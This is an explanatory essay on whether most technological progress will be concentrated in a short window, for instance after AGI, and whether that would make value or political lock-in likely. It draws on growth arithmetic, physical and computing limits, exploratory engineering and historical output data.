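# Will most technological progress happen in a short window, and would that make lock-in likely?

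## What the question asks, and why the measure matters

Some writers on the long-term future hold that a civilisation makes most of its technological progress in a short window, very brief compared with its whole lifespan, and that little remains to discover afterwards. Several of them place the window close to the present. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, to take over invention and quickly make the remaining discoveries. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, could soon develop all sorts of technologies that are possible in theory, from molecular manufacturing to self-replicating space probes. Others expect most discovery to come later, because most thinking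 will happen later.

The timing matters because new technology has often upset whoever held power. Castles favoured defenders, for example, until new means of attack overcame them. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this source of disruption would disappear once a society had discovered essentially everything it could discover. The rulers and values of the day might then last far longer than any before them. Political and moral change also has other causes: people die and leave power to successors who think differently, leaders blunder, epidemics strike and foreign rivals invade. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could weaken those causes too, but that claim needs a separate argument.

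### Four ways to measure progress

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses "technology" broadly, to mean all the useful know-how that people pass on through culture, including language, tractors, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. He is wary of the word "progress" because it suggests that things are getting better, which more technology does not guarantee. Technological progress in the neutral sense is growth in what people can do, for good or ill. There are at least four ways to measure it.

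Growth in output is the easiest measure of technological progress to use, because governments already collect the figures. But output also rises when people work longer hours or build more machines of a kind they already have.

A count of major inventions is closer to what most people mean by technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a list of this kind to show how much happened between 1925 and 2025. The list includes penicillin, jet aircraft, the digital computer and the atomic bomb, as well as ideas such as game theory and universal human rights. Someone has to decide what belongs on such a list, and a plain count gives every entry the same weight.

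Measuring proportional gains in what a given input can do avoids that problem. In late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with the language model GPT-3.5. By early 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a better model could do it for about $0.04, a 500-fold gain in tokens per dollar. Economists measure such gains for whole economies with total factor productivity, which is output relative to a combined index of labour and capital. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), the economic historian Alexander Field calls its growth a rough measure of how fast a society's knowledge improves.

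The last measure is the share of all discoverable technology that people have already found. Its great drawback is that nobody knows the total. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture gives a reason to think that a meaningful total exists. It holds that, unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Counting basic capabilities keeps the total from growing with each new version of a product. Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physical law but too hard to develop however long people try, or people might continue doing research and never develop it. Engineers can often work out from known laws that a machine is possible long before anyone can build it, which gives a lower bound on the total but leaves out technologies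 that rest on ideas nobody has had yet.

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose that a civilisation lasts a million years and that 1,000 major technologies are possible. In one decade it invents 50 of them, which multiply its output per unit of energy by a million. Over the rest of that time it invents 150 more, which raise output per unit of energy by another factor of ten, and then it gives up research. It also spreads to other planets and ends up using 10,000 times as much energy as it did during that decade.

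| Measure | During the decade | Over the civilisation's life | Decade's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (starting output = 1) | about 1 million | about 100 billion | 0.001% |
| Major inventions | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Proportional gain in output per unit of energy | 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 7 orders of magnitude | 86% |
| Share of discoverable technology | 50 | 1,000 possible | 5% |

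The decade holds nearly all of the progress or almost none of it, depending on the measure. Even for a single measure, the share depends on how growth is counted. Output grows by eleven orders of magnitude in all, six of them in the decade, so the decade's share of output growth is 55% if we count orders of magnitude rather than absolute increases.

Real economies provide milder cases. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field 2003) gives that title to the years 1929–1941 in the United States, despite the Great Depression. Total factor productivity outside farming and government grew by almost 3% a year over the period. A blog post, *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011), quotes Field as saying that the economy produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no more labour or private capital. Output and productivity diverged more sharply during the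 war. American factories made more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, yet manufacturing productivity plummeted between 1941 and 1945. Field attributes this to manufacturers having to switch suddenly to goods they had little experience of making, while materials and labour ran short. Whether the war looks like a triumph or a setback therefore depends on whether one measures output or productivity.

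The choice of dates also affects the result. The economist John Kendrick had earlier found productivity growth of 2% a year for 1919–1929 and only 1.6% for 1929–1937, which would make the 1920s the better decade. Field objects that 1937 was still a depressed year, with one American worker in seven unemployed, whereas 1929 was prosperous. He ends the period in 1941 instead, when the economy was closer to full employment, and gets 2.27% from Kendrick's own data. Field also believes that the 1930s produced many techniques that firms exploited only in the 1950s and 1960s. If he is right, measured productivity can surge decades after the discoveries that caused it.

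The share of discoverable technology is the most relevant measure for lock-in, since only undiscovered technology can still surprise a ruler. It is a crude measure, because one new weapon may unsettle more governments than a hundred improvements in lighting. It also has the least data, and most of the evidence about the window concerns output, inventions or efficiency.

### Three sizes of window

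"Short" can mean very different lengths of time. In the widest version of the claim, the window is about ten thousand years within a future of millions of years or more. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom a trend lasting a few thousand years is very brief. The economist Robin Hanson uses a still larger scale. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he argues that useful innovation must end "soon" relative to the billions of years a universe lasts. A million more years of growth at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10 to the power of 3,000, which seems physically impossible.

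A narrower version of the question concerns the few centuries around now. Karnofsky observes that the vast bulk of scientific and technological advance so far has happened within a few hundred years, a sliver of the millions of years the human species has existed. Whether those same centuries will hold most of the progress there will ever be depends on how much is still to come, which the historical charts cannot show. Karnofsky expects the sliver still to look like an outlier billions of years from now. MacAskill refers to a window of about this size when he suggests, in a passage Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that the values humanity adopts in the next few centuries might shape the entire future.

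The narrowest version of the question is about the one or two decades after AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably drive as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world made in the last hundred. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening in a single decade. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less.

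This claim is about speed, and it leaves open how much would remain to be discovered after the decade. If ten thousand years' worth of progress at the old pace lay ahead, a decade that delivered a century's worth would supply 1% of it. On his website, the interviewer Vikas Shah quotes Bostrom's stronger claim that superintelligence could realise the whole range of physically possible technologies "in short order", so that developments that once seemed millennia away would arrive soon after machine intelligence does. A short window in the narrowest sense requires something like Bostrom's claim to be true, not just fast progress.

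Evidence that most progress will fit into the widest window, ten thousand years, is therefore not evidence that it will fit into the narrowest, two decades, although anything that fits into two decades also fits into ten thousand years. If physics somehow ruled out more than ten thousand further years of progress, discoveries might still arrive at an even pace throughout, and any two decades would then hold 0.2% of them. The difference also matters politically. Two decades can fit inside one ruler's reign, while ten thousand years is some 400 human generations, which leaves plenty of time for values to change while inventions keep arriving.

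### Technological maturity and lock-in

Bostrom and others call the end of the window technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has invented essentially all the major technologies it could. If the Technological Completion Conjecture is true, any civilisation that never stops doing research will eventually reach maturity, though the conjecture doesn't specify when. Maturity is different from stagnation. The civilisation in the invented example stopped with four-fifths of the possible technologies undiscovered, so its rulers would still have to worry that somebody might resume the search.

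Lock-in is harder to define. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His examples are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia with no way out. On this understanding, lock-in means that the key features of the world have become almost impossible to change.

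Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty instead, in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report that Forethought quotes at length. A feature of civilisation is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. This definition can apply even when change is still possible. Suppose a dictator could abolish her own regime at any time, but everyone can be confident that she never will. Her regime counts as locked in because its long-run outcome is no longer in much doubt, though it would not count under a definition that required change to be impossible. MacAskill regards cases like hers as some of the central ones that the word ought to cover.

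Under the uncertainty definition, lock-in can also occur in a society that keeps changing. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence. Even if the winner's form of government later changed beyond recognition, the victory could still shift what one should expect of the distant future. The definition is vague, and Forethought accepts that it has no sharp cutoff. Suppose ten value systems each have a 10% chance of prevailing. An event that gives one of them a 95% chance is plainly lock-in, but an event that only eliminates three of the ten may or may not be, depending on what counts as a significant fall in uncertainty.

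Value lock-in applies the same definition to the values of powerful actors. It occurs when all of them come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and any of them are very unlikely to adopt values from outside that set later. Particular rulers may still be replaced. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a given person or regime does, and he counts any method people hold for revising their own views as one of their values.

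All of these definitions rest on path-dependence, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Most path-dependence is slight or soon fades. MacAskill is interested in effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and that change the expected value of the far future. He sees lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

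The debate contains two questions. The first is whether most technological progress falls in a short window, which may depend on how progress is measured and how long the window is. The second is whether such a concentration would make lock-in likely. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. A short window would not necessarily lead to lock-in. Invention might end within decades of AGI, but rival states and new generations could remain, and their values could keep changing for other reasons. Lock-in might also come first and end invention while most technology was still undiscovered, for instance if a world government used AGI to enforce a constitution and then banned further research.

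## What physical limits say about how long progress can last

Physics offers the firmest evidence that fast progress is temporary. If the world economy kept growing at its present rate, within ten thousand years it would need more matter and energy than the galaxy contains. It is much harder to infer from this when growth will slow, or whether invention will slow along with output.

### The growth arithmetic

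In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumes the economy grows 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the most developed economies. Output would then double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Karnofsky deliberately overcounts the atoms by taking a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Much of that mass is probably dark matter, which is not made of atoms. The galaxy is also more than 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of it in 8,200 years. Most things people value also require more than one atom. A human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, so the whole galaxy could supply at most 10⁴² bodies. Today's population would pass that number in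 about 3,700 years if it grew by 2% a year.

Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He supposes the economy doubles every 15 years, or grows 4.7% a year, for 10,000 years. It would then double 667 times and grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. Since the world has roughly ten billion (10¹⁰) people, each of the galaxy's 10⁷⁰ atoms would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

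Over the same 10,000 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies output by only 10⁸⁶, which is 10¹⁶ present-day world economies per atom. Hanson's figure in the same unit is 10¹³⁰. Nearly all of the difference comes from the growth rate. The number of atoms matters little, because a number a thousand times lower would raise 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ and bring the limit forward by only 350 years.

| Growth per year | Growth in output over 10,000 years | Years until output reaches one present-day world economy per atom |
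|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 22,000-fold | 161,000 |
| 1% | about 10⁴³-fold | 16,200 |
| 2% | about 10⁸⁶-fold | 8,100 |
| 3% | about 10¹²⁸-fold | 5,500 |
| 4.7% (Hanson) | about 10²⁰⁰-fold | 3,500 |

The choice of inputs therefore moves the limit by a few thousand years, but growth at anything like present rates would still reach it within 10,000 years. An economy growing by 1% a year, however, would still be far short of one world economy per atom after that time.

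Energy use sets a tighter limit. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy starts from the 18 terawatts that humanity uses now and assumes this grows by 2.3% a year, which is close to the average over the past century and multiplies it by ten every 100 years. At that rate, in just over 400 years humanity would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth provides. It would use the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy in 2,400, long before anyone could have travelled to most of them.

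Nuclear fusion would not help much, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Murphy calculates that at this rate of growth, waste heat alone would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Energy use could keep growing in space, but on Earth it can grow at this pace for only a few centuries. Murphy expects growth to stop sooner, because fossil fuels drove most of it and the growth rate has been falling for 50 years.

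### Whether value could keep rising without more matter

The main objection to these arguments is that economic output measures value, which can grow faster than the use of materials or energy. An email takes far less material than a letter and is often worth more to the recipient. Murphy's own figures show a milder form of this. World output has grown by about 3% a year and energy use by about 2%, because the energy needed per dollar of output has fallen by roughly 1% a year.

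The economist Bryan Caplan took the objection to its extreme in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009). He imagined a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine, where anything she thinks of happens. Caplan asked Hanson why we shouldn't call her infinitely richer than we are if she regards the simulation as a good substitute for reality.

Hanson answered by asking what gambles a person would accept. Suppose someone living at subsistence level can either move up to today's average income, twenty times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10¹⁴⁰ times a subsistence income if every die shows a one. If her wellbeing rises with the square root of her income, a common way to model dislike of risk, she should roll the dice. The prize would multiply her present wellbeing by 10⁷⁰, which more than makes up for the one in 10⁶⁹ chance of winning it. Hanson doubts that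 any experience could be good enough for a human to take that gamble, though he allows that one could perhaps design creatures who would.

Karnofsky makes a similar reply in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, using a different thought experiment. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that in a "perfect year" every second is that good. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a perfect year is worth 3 × 10⁷ times the world's annual output. (Karnofsky writes 3 × 10⁸, a slip that changes the dates below by little more than a century.) He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later each atom's year would have to be worth 20 billion perfect years.

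This argument appeals to intuition, and Karnofsky concedes that it is not a mathematical proof. It also applies only to growth in what people care about, and official statistics could diverge from that because they depend on prices and on which goods people buy. But anyone who expects 2% growth to last ten thousand years needs a positive reason to think so, and a trend a couple of hundred years old is weak evidence.

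Murphy's more economic reply supposes that physical production stops growing while the whole economy expands tenfold every century. If physical goods start as half of the economy, they are 5% of it after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would become almost free relative to income, although everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. In rich countries, food has already fallen from most of a household's budget to a small part, but farm output was growing at the time. The reply is plausible for goods whose supply is fixed, but it does not show how small their share of the economy could get before their price stopped falling, so it gives no firm date for the end of growth.

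### What the arithmetic leaves open

Present growth rates almost certainly cannot last another ten thousand years. Karnofsky describes three alternatives: stagnation, in which growth fades away; explosion, in which it speeds up until it reaches physical limits; and collapse. He thinks explosion is more likely than stagnation, largely because growth has accelerated over the long run of history. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years before reaching physical limits, and one that doubled every month for about 20. The same limits therefore allow the period of rapid progress to last decades, centuries or millennia.

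Growth could also be spread evenly over a very long time. If output can grow by at most 70 orders of magnitude in total, a civilisation that lasts a million years could grow at a steady 0.016% a year, but could not average more than that. Today's growth of 2% a year is more than a hundred times faster, so the present must be a very unusual period if civilisation lasts that long.

The next few centuries could be unusual without containing most of the growth. Three centuries of growth at 2% a year add up to 2.6 of the 70 orders of magnitude, or less than 4%. Those centuries would contain most of the growth only if it accelerated or the true ceiling were much lower.

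Output can also grow without invention, as in the earlier example of a civilisation that gave up research and spread to other planets. A civilisation that could no longer increase its energy use could still keep inventing, and Murphy himself says that innovation need not end when growth does. The number of ways to arrange a set of atoms is vastly greater than the number of atoms, so whether useful ideas can run out is a separate question from whether physical growth must end.

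### How far computing could improve

Physical limits on particular technologies are more directly relevant to invention. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives rough estimates of how much further effective compute for AI could grow. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it can rise through better software, better chips or more chips.

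The software estimate uses the human brain as a benchmark. Learning over a human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Forethought projected that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, software could still improve by at least five orders of magnitude. The brain is also not the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain evolved through blind search under tight biological constraints. Forethought adds four to ten orders of magnitude for such reasons, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve. This is the least certain of the estimates, because nobody knows how to compare an operation in a brain with one in a chip, and the figure for additional gains rests largely on judgement.

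The chip estimate starts from a law of physics. To erase a bit, a computer takes a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 and sets it to a known value. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. At temperature *T*, that means releasing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This is Landauer's limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it comes to

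1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are lost because the operation takes in two numbers and returns only one, and a couple more are lost in intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude less, and improvements to the present kind of transistor can probably provide only two of those orders of magnitude.

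To get there, engineers would have to improve more than the arithmetic units. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that a 16-bit operation on a modern chip takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5,000.

Computers could also become more efficient than Landauer's limit at room temperature allows, in two ways. The limit falls with temperature, so a computer in deep space could use less energy per operation, although on Earth the energy spent on refrigeration would cancel the gain. The limit also applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further. Forethought does not include reversible computing in the total.

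These figures allow an estimate of how much of one technology's progress has already happened. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), energy per computation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s. If another 6.5 orders of magnitude remain, conventional computing has made about two-thirds of all its efficiency gains, measured in orders of magnitude, in some 80 years. At the historical pace of one doubling roughly every 1.57 years, the rest would take another 34 years. The whole window would be little more than a century, although progress has already slowed and reversible computing might extend it.

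The third source of growth is making more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these allow about five orders of magnitude of growth. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more, for a total of 14.

Together, the three sources give 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the energy of the whole Sun. Gaining 32 orders of magnitude would take 32 years at a tenfold gain every year, or 320 years at a tenfold gain every decade. These figures are not forecasts, because gains would probably slow as each limit came closer. Up to 14 of the 32 orders of magnitude come from making more chips, which is not technological progress in the relevant sense. The other 18 come from better software and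 better chips, and would take 18 years at the faster pace or 180 at the slower one.

Another estimate leaves a great deal of room for computing to grow, even with today's kind of transistor and a small fraction of Earth's energy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, multiplies 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule by 1% of the energy that Earth gives off each year, which comes to about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. That is enough for about four trillion training runs a year the size of Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, which the model's documentation lists as the largest up to that time, at roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

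### Technologies already close to a limit

Many older machines have much less room to improve. No engine or lamp can turn more than 100% of its energy into useful work or light, so a device that is already 50% efficient can at most double its performance, as Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) points out. The post puts the efficiency of electric motors at 80–90%. Light-emitting diodes are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs but only a factor of three below the theoretical limit for white light. If lighting kept improving tenfold per century, it would reach that limit before 2100.

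In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding (2021) argues that growth is unlikely to speed up dramatically because many technologies have reached hard physical limits and can improve only marginally from here. His examples include pumps and motors, which are about 90% efficient, and the best solar panels, which exceed 40%.

In *The future of growth* (2017), Vinding argues more broadly that growth rates must fall to near zero soon on a cosmic timescale. Besides Hanson's argument about atoms and Murphy's about energy, he cites two limits on computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computers continued to double in power every two years, they would reach the ultimate limits of a one-kilogram machine within 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could keep up such doubling for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed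 of light. Vinding adds that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but by only about 3% after it had doubled in size three more times, whereas in earlier history three doublings had usually brought faster growth. He does not rule out another acceleration.

The limits Vinding cites support his long-run conclusion, but his examples of mature machines are less convincing. Other processes remain very inefficient. According to *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, a typical field turns only about 0.1% of the solar energy it receives into food, and rock crushing is about 1% efficient. A technology can also be near its limit in one respect and far from it in another. Doubling the efficiency of solar panels would be very hard, but making them with much less energy may not be. Efficiency limits also don't prevent engineers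 from building machines that do new things. Electric motors were already close to their maximum efficiency when engineers began putting them into drones and robots.

Near-zero growth would not necessarily count against a short window. If growth fades over the next century or two and never recovers, the centuries around the present might contain most of the progress there will ever be, even without a growth explosion. But if growth faded only because research had become too expensive, the result would be stagnation rather than technological maturity.

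### Working out how hard a technology is

Some researchers try to design future machines in enough detail to see what it would take to build them. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) call this exploratory engineering, which means finding techniques that fit known physics and that people could plausibly master one day. They apply it to sending self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach.

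They begin with the probe's payload, which must land and build copies of itself. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that produces more acorns, so they settle on 30 grams for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms. They take as an upper bound a conservative design from 1980 that weighed 500 tonnes. Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, since carrying fuel for the launch would make them far too heavy, and rockets would slow them at their destinations.

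The energy for the launches would come from solar collectors made from material mined on Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface would power machines that mined it and threw material into orbit. Factories there would turn the material into collectors, which would beam power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected energy is usable, that a tenth of that goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Because each batch speeds up the next, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Launching fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light towards more than 700 million galaxies would then take as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours.

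The result depends on assumptions about replicators, rockets and dust. With the 500-tonne replicator, the six hours become 11,400 years. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said that a fusion engine 45% less efficient would stretch the heavy version to a billion years, while the light version would still take only about 15 years. He advised critics to look for fundamental limits on rocket efficiency and on how small a replicator can be. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust grains as assumed, unshielded probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

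The 31-year period starts only once people have automated mining, automated factories and an AI able to run them, so it isn't a forecast of when such a project could happen. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that these technologies will be available within a few millennia. They say it is much easier to show that a machine is possible than to judge when or how anyone could build it. The study is good evidence that a mature civilisation could act quickly on a vast scale, but it provides little evidence about how long a civilisation takes to become mature.

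A more recent study of solar power, *The AI industrial explosion, part 4: cheap power* (2026), asks how fast an energy system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. Damon Binder, who wrote it, has a doctorate in physics and is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. An energy system cannot double in less time than it takes to generate the energy used to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate that much, and most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder instead designs a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, with light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick.

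With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system has an energy payback time of about ten days, although the panel is only about 25% efficient. Vinding's example therefore understates how much solar power could improve, since its payback time could improve more than thirtyfold with no great gain in efficiency. Materials production has less room to improve. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum of energy, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. Even if every process in Binder's system reached its minimum, the payback time would fall only to about three days.

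Robots must also build the factories that make the panels, and materials take time to move through them. Allowing for both, Binder finds that the system could double every 16 days at best. Starting from today's world energy use, the panels would cover all the land on Earth after between eight and nine doublings, which would take less than five months at that pace. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short well before then, so later panels would need different materials or new sources of these two.

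Binder calls these figures upper bounds. The design needs abundant robot labour, solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Chips and robots have longer supply chains than panels and could slow the whole process. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using present production methods could double in about seven months at best, and that free energy would shorten this only to about five and a half. Even nanotechnology, machines that build with individual molecules, would have to store and transmit power. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. Binder cannot rule out energy production doubling in several days, but this would require tiny machines to do everything locally.

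Binder (2026) claims in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without any new breakthroughs. If he is right, industrial output could explode even while technology stood still. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

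Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody is estimating how hard particular technologies would be to develop. The essay quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Whether that is realistic depends on how hard these technologies are to develop as well as on how capable the AI is.

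Epoch AI proposes estimating how long AI workers would need to develop one precisely defined technology, given explicit assumptions about the workers, such as their number, speed and access to machinery. One could start by assuming a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too, so nobody would have to predict how a superintelligence thinks.

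Exploratory engineering has had some successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases because they succeeded, and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. Both men showed that something could work, which is easier than predicting when it will.

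Binder's solar study is the only public example Epoch AI could think of that combines such engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. The study allows for decades of engineering advances and then calculates how fast robots could build the result. But it doesn't estimate how long AI researchers would take to make those advances, which matters most for the length of the window.

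## What the historical record shows

History is the only direct evidence of how quickly people make discoveries, which engineering studies such as Binder's do not settle. Most technological progress so far came in the last few centuries, though there are signs that it is getting harder to sustain.

### Counts of discoveries

Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* lists major inventions and discoveries starting in 4 million BC. Karnofsky found that 553 of its 654 pages, or 85%, cover the years after 1500, which make up about 0.01% of that time. He also cites a dataset that ranks historical figures by how much space reference works give them. It starts in 800 BC and has over ten times as many scientific entries after 1500 as before, or more than 40 times as many per century.

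Both counts depend on what editors chose to include. Recent discoveries left better records, and nobody knows who made the first bow or boat. Karnofsky grants that such works may favour the recent past but thinks the overall picture is right. The bias would have to be large to overturn that picture. Asimov would have had to give the years before 1500 more than five times as many pages to make the two periods equal, and the five centuries since 1500 would still contain half the discoveries made in four million years.

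The rate of increase also depends on how important a discovery must be to count. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) cites figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showing that since 1750 the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years, while the number of "important" discoveries has doubled about every 20. At those rates, the number of journals grows by about ten times as large a factor over two centuries as the number of important discoveries.

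### World output since 10,000 BC

Economic output gives a more continuous series, although the early part is mostly guesswork. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compiled one of the most careful versions in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. He put output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on four million people living at subsistence level on $400 a year each. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much.

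Gross world product was only $741 billion in 1820, so 99% of the absolute increase came in the two centuries since. Those two centuries also account for 2.0 of the 4.7 orders of magnitude of growth, or 43%. Both shares are very high, given that the two centuries make up less than 2% of the period.

Roodman had estimates of world income per head for only two dates before 1500, AD 1 and 1000. He filled the gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. The Black Death shows how this can mislead. Historians think it raised the incomes of Europeans who survived, but in Roodman's series world income per head falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400. The population figures are uncertain too. Roodman borrows error ranges from a database built for climate research, which allows for errors of 100% in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1 and 25% in 1700.

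Published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but they share sources, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found that four well-known series essentially recombine six earlier datasets. The early figures in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) come mainly from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admit, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

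### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman then fitted a curve to the series. Its core is the equation

*g* = *sY*ᴮ,

where *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is world output, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential, with the same percentage increase every year. If *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that a bigger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy bigger still. Roodman's full model adds depreciation and random shocks, so that history could have gone faster or slower.

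Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate, *g*, by about 46%. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. The equation implies that 1/*g* falls by *B* every year, so after 1/(*Bg*) years it reaches zero and growth becomes infinite. His median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

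Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the year in which Roodman's model reaches infinity. He scaled the early figures up and down in line with their uncertainty, and the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. Recent data matter much more. When he fitted the same model to data ending in 2000, it reached infinity in 2031, so adding another 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later.

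Earlier fits had the same problem. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated from past growth that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Hanson's best accelerating curve for output reached infinity in 2004, and Roodman's model gives 2022 when fitted to an older output series that ends in 2000. Growth had not exploded by either date.

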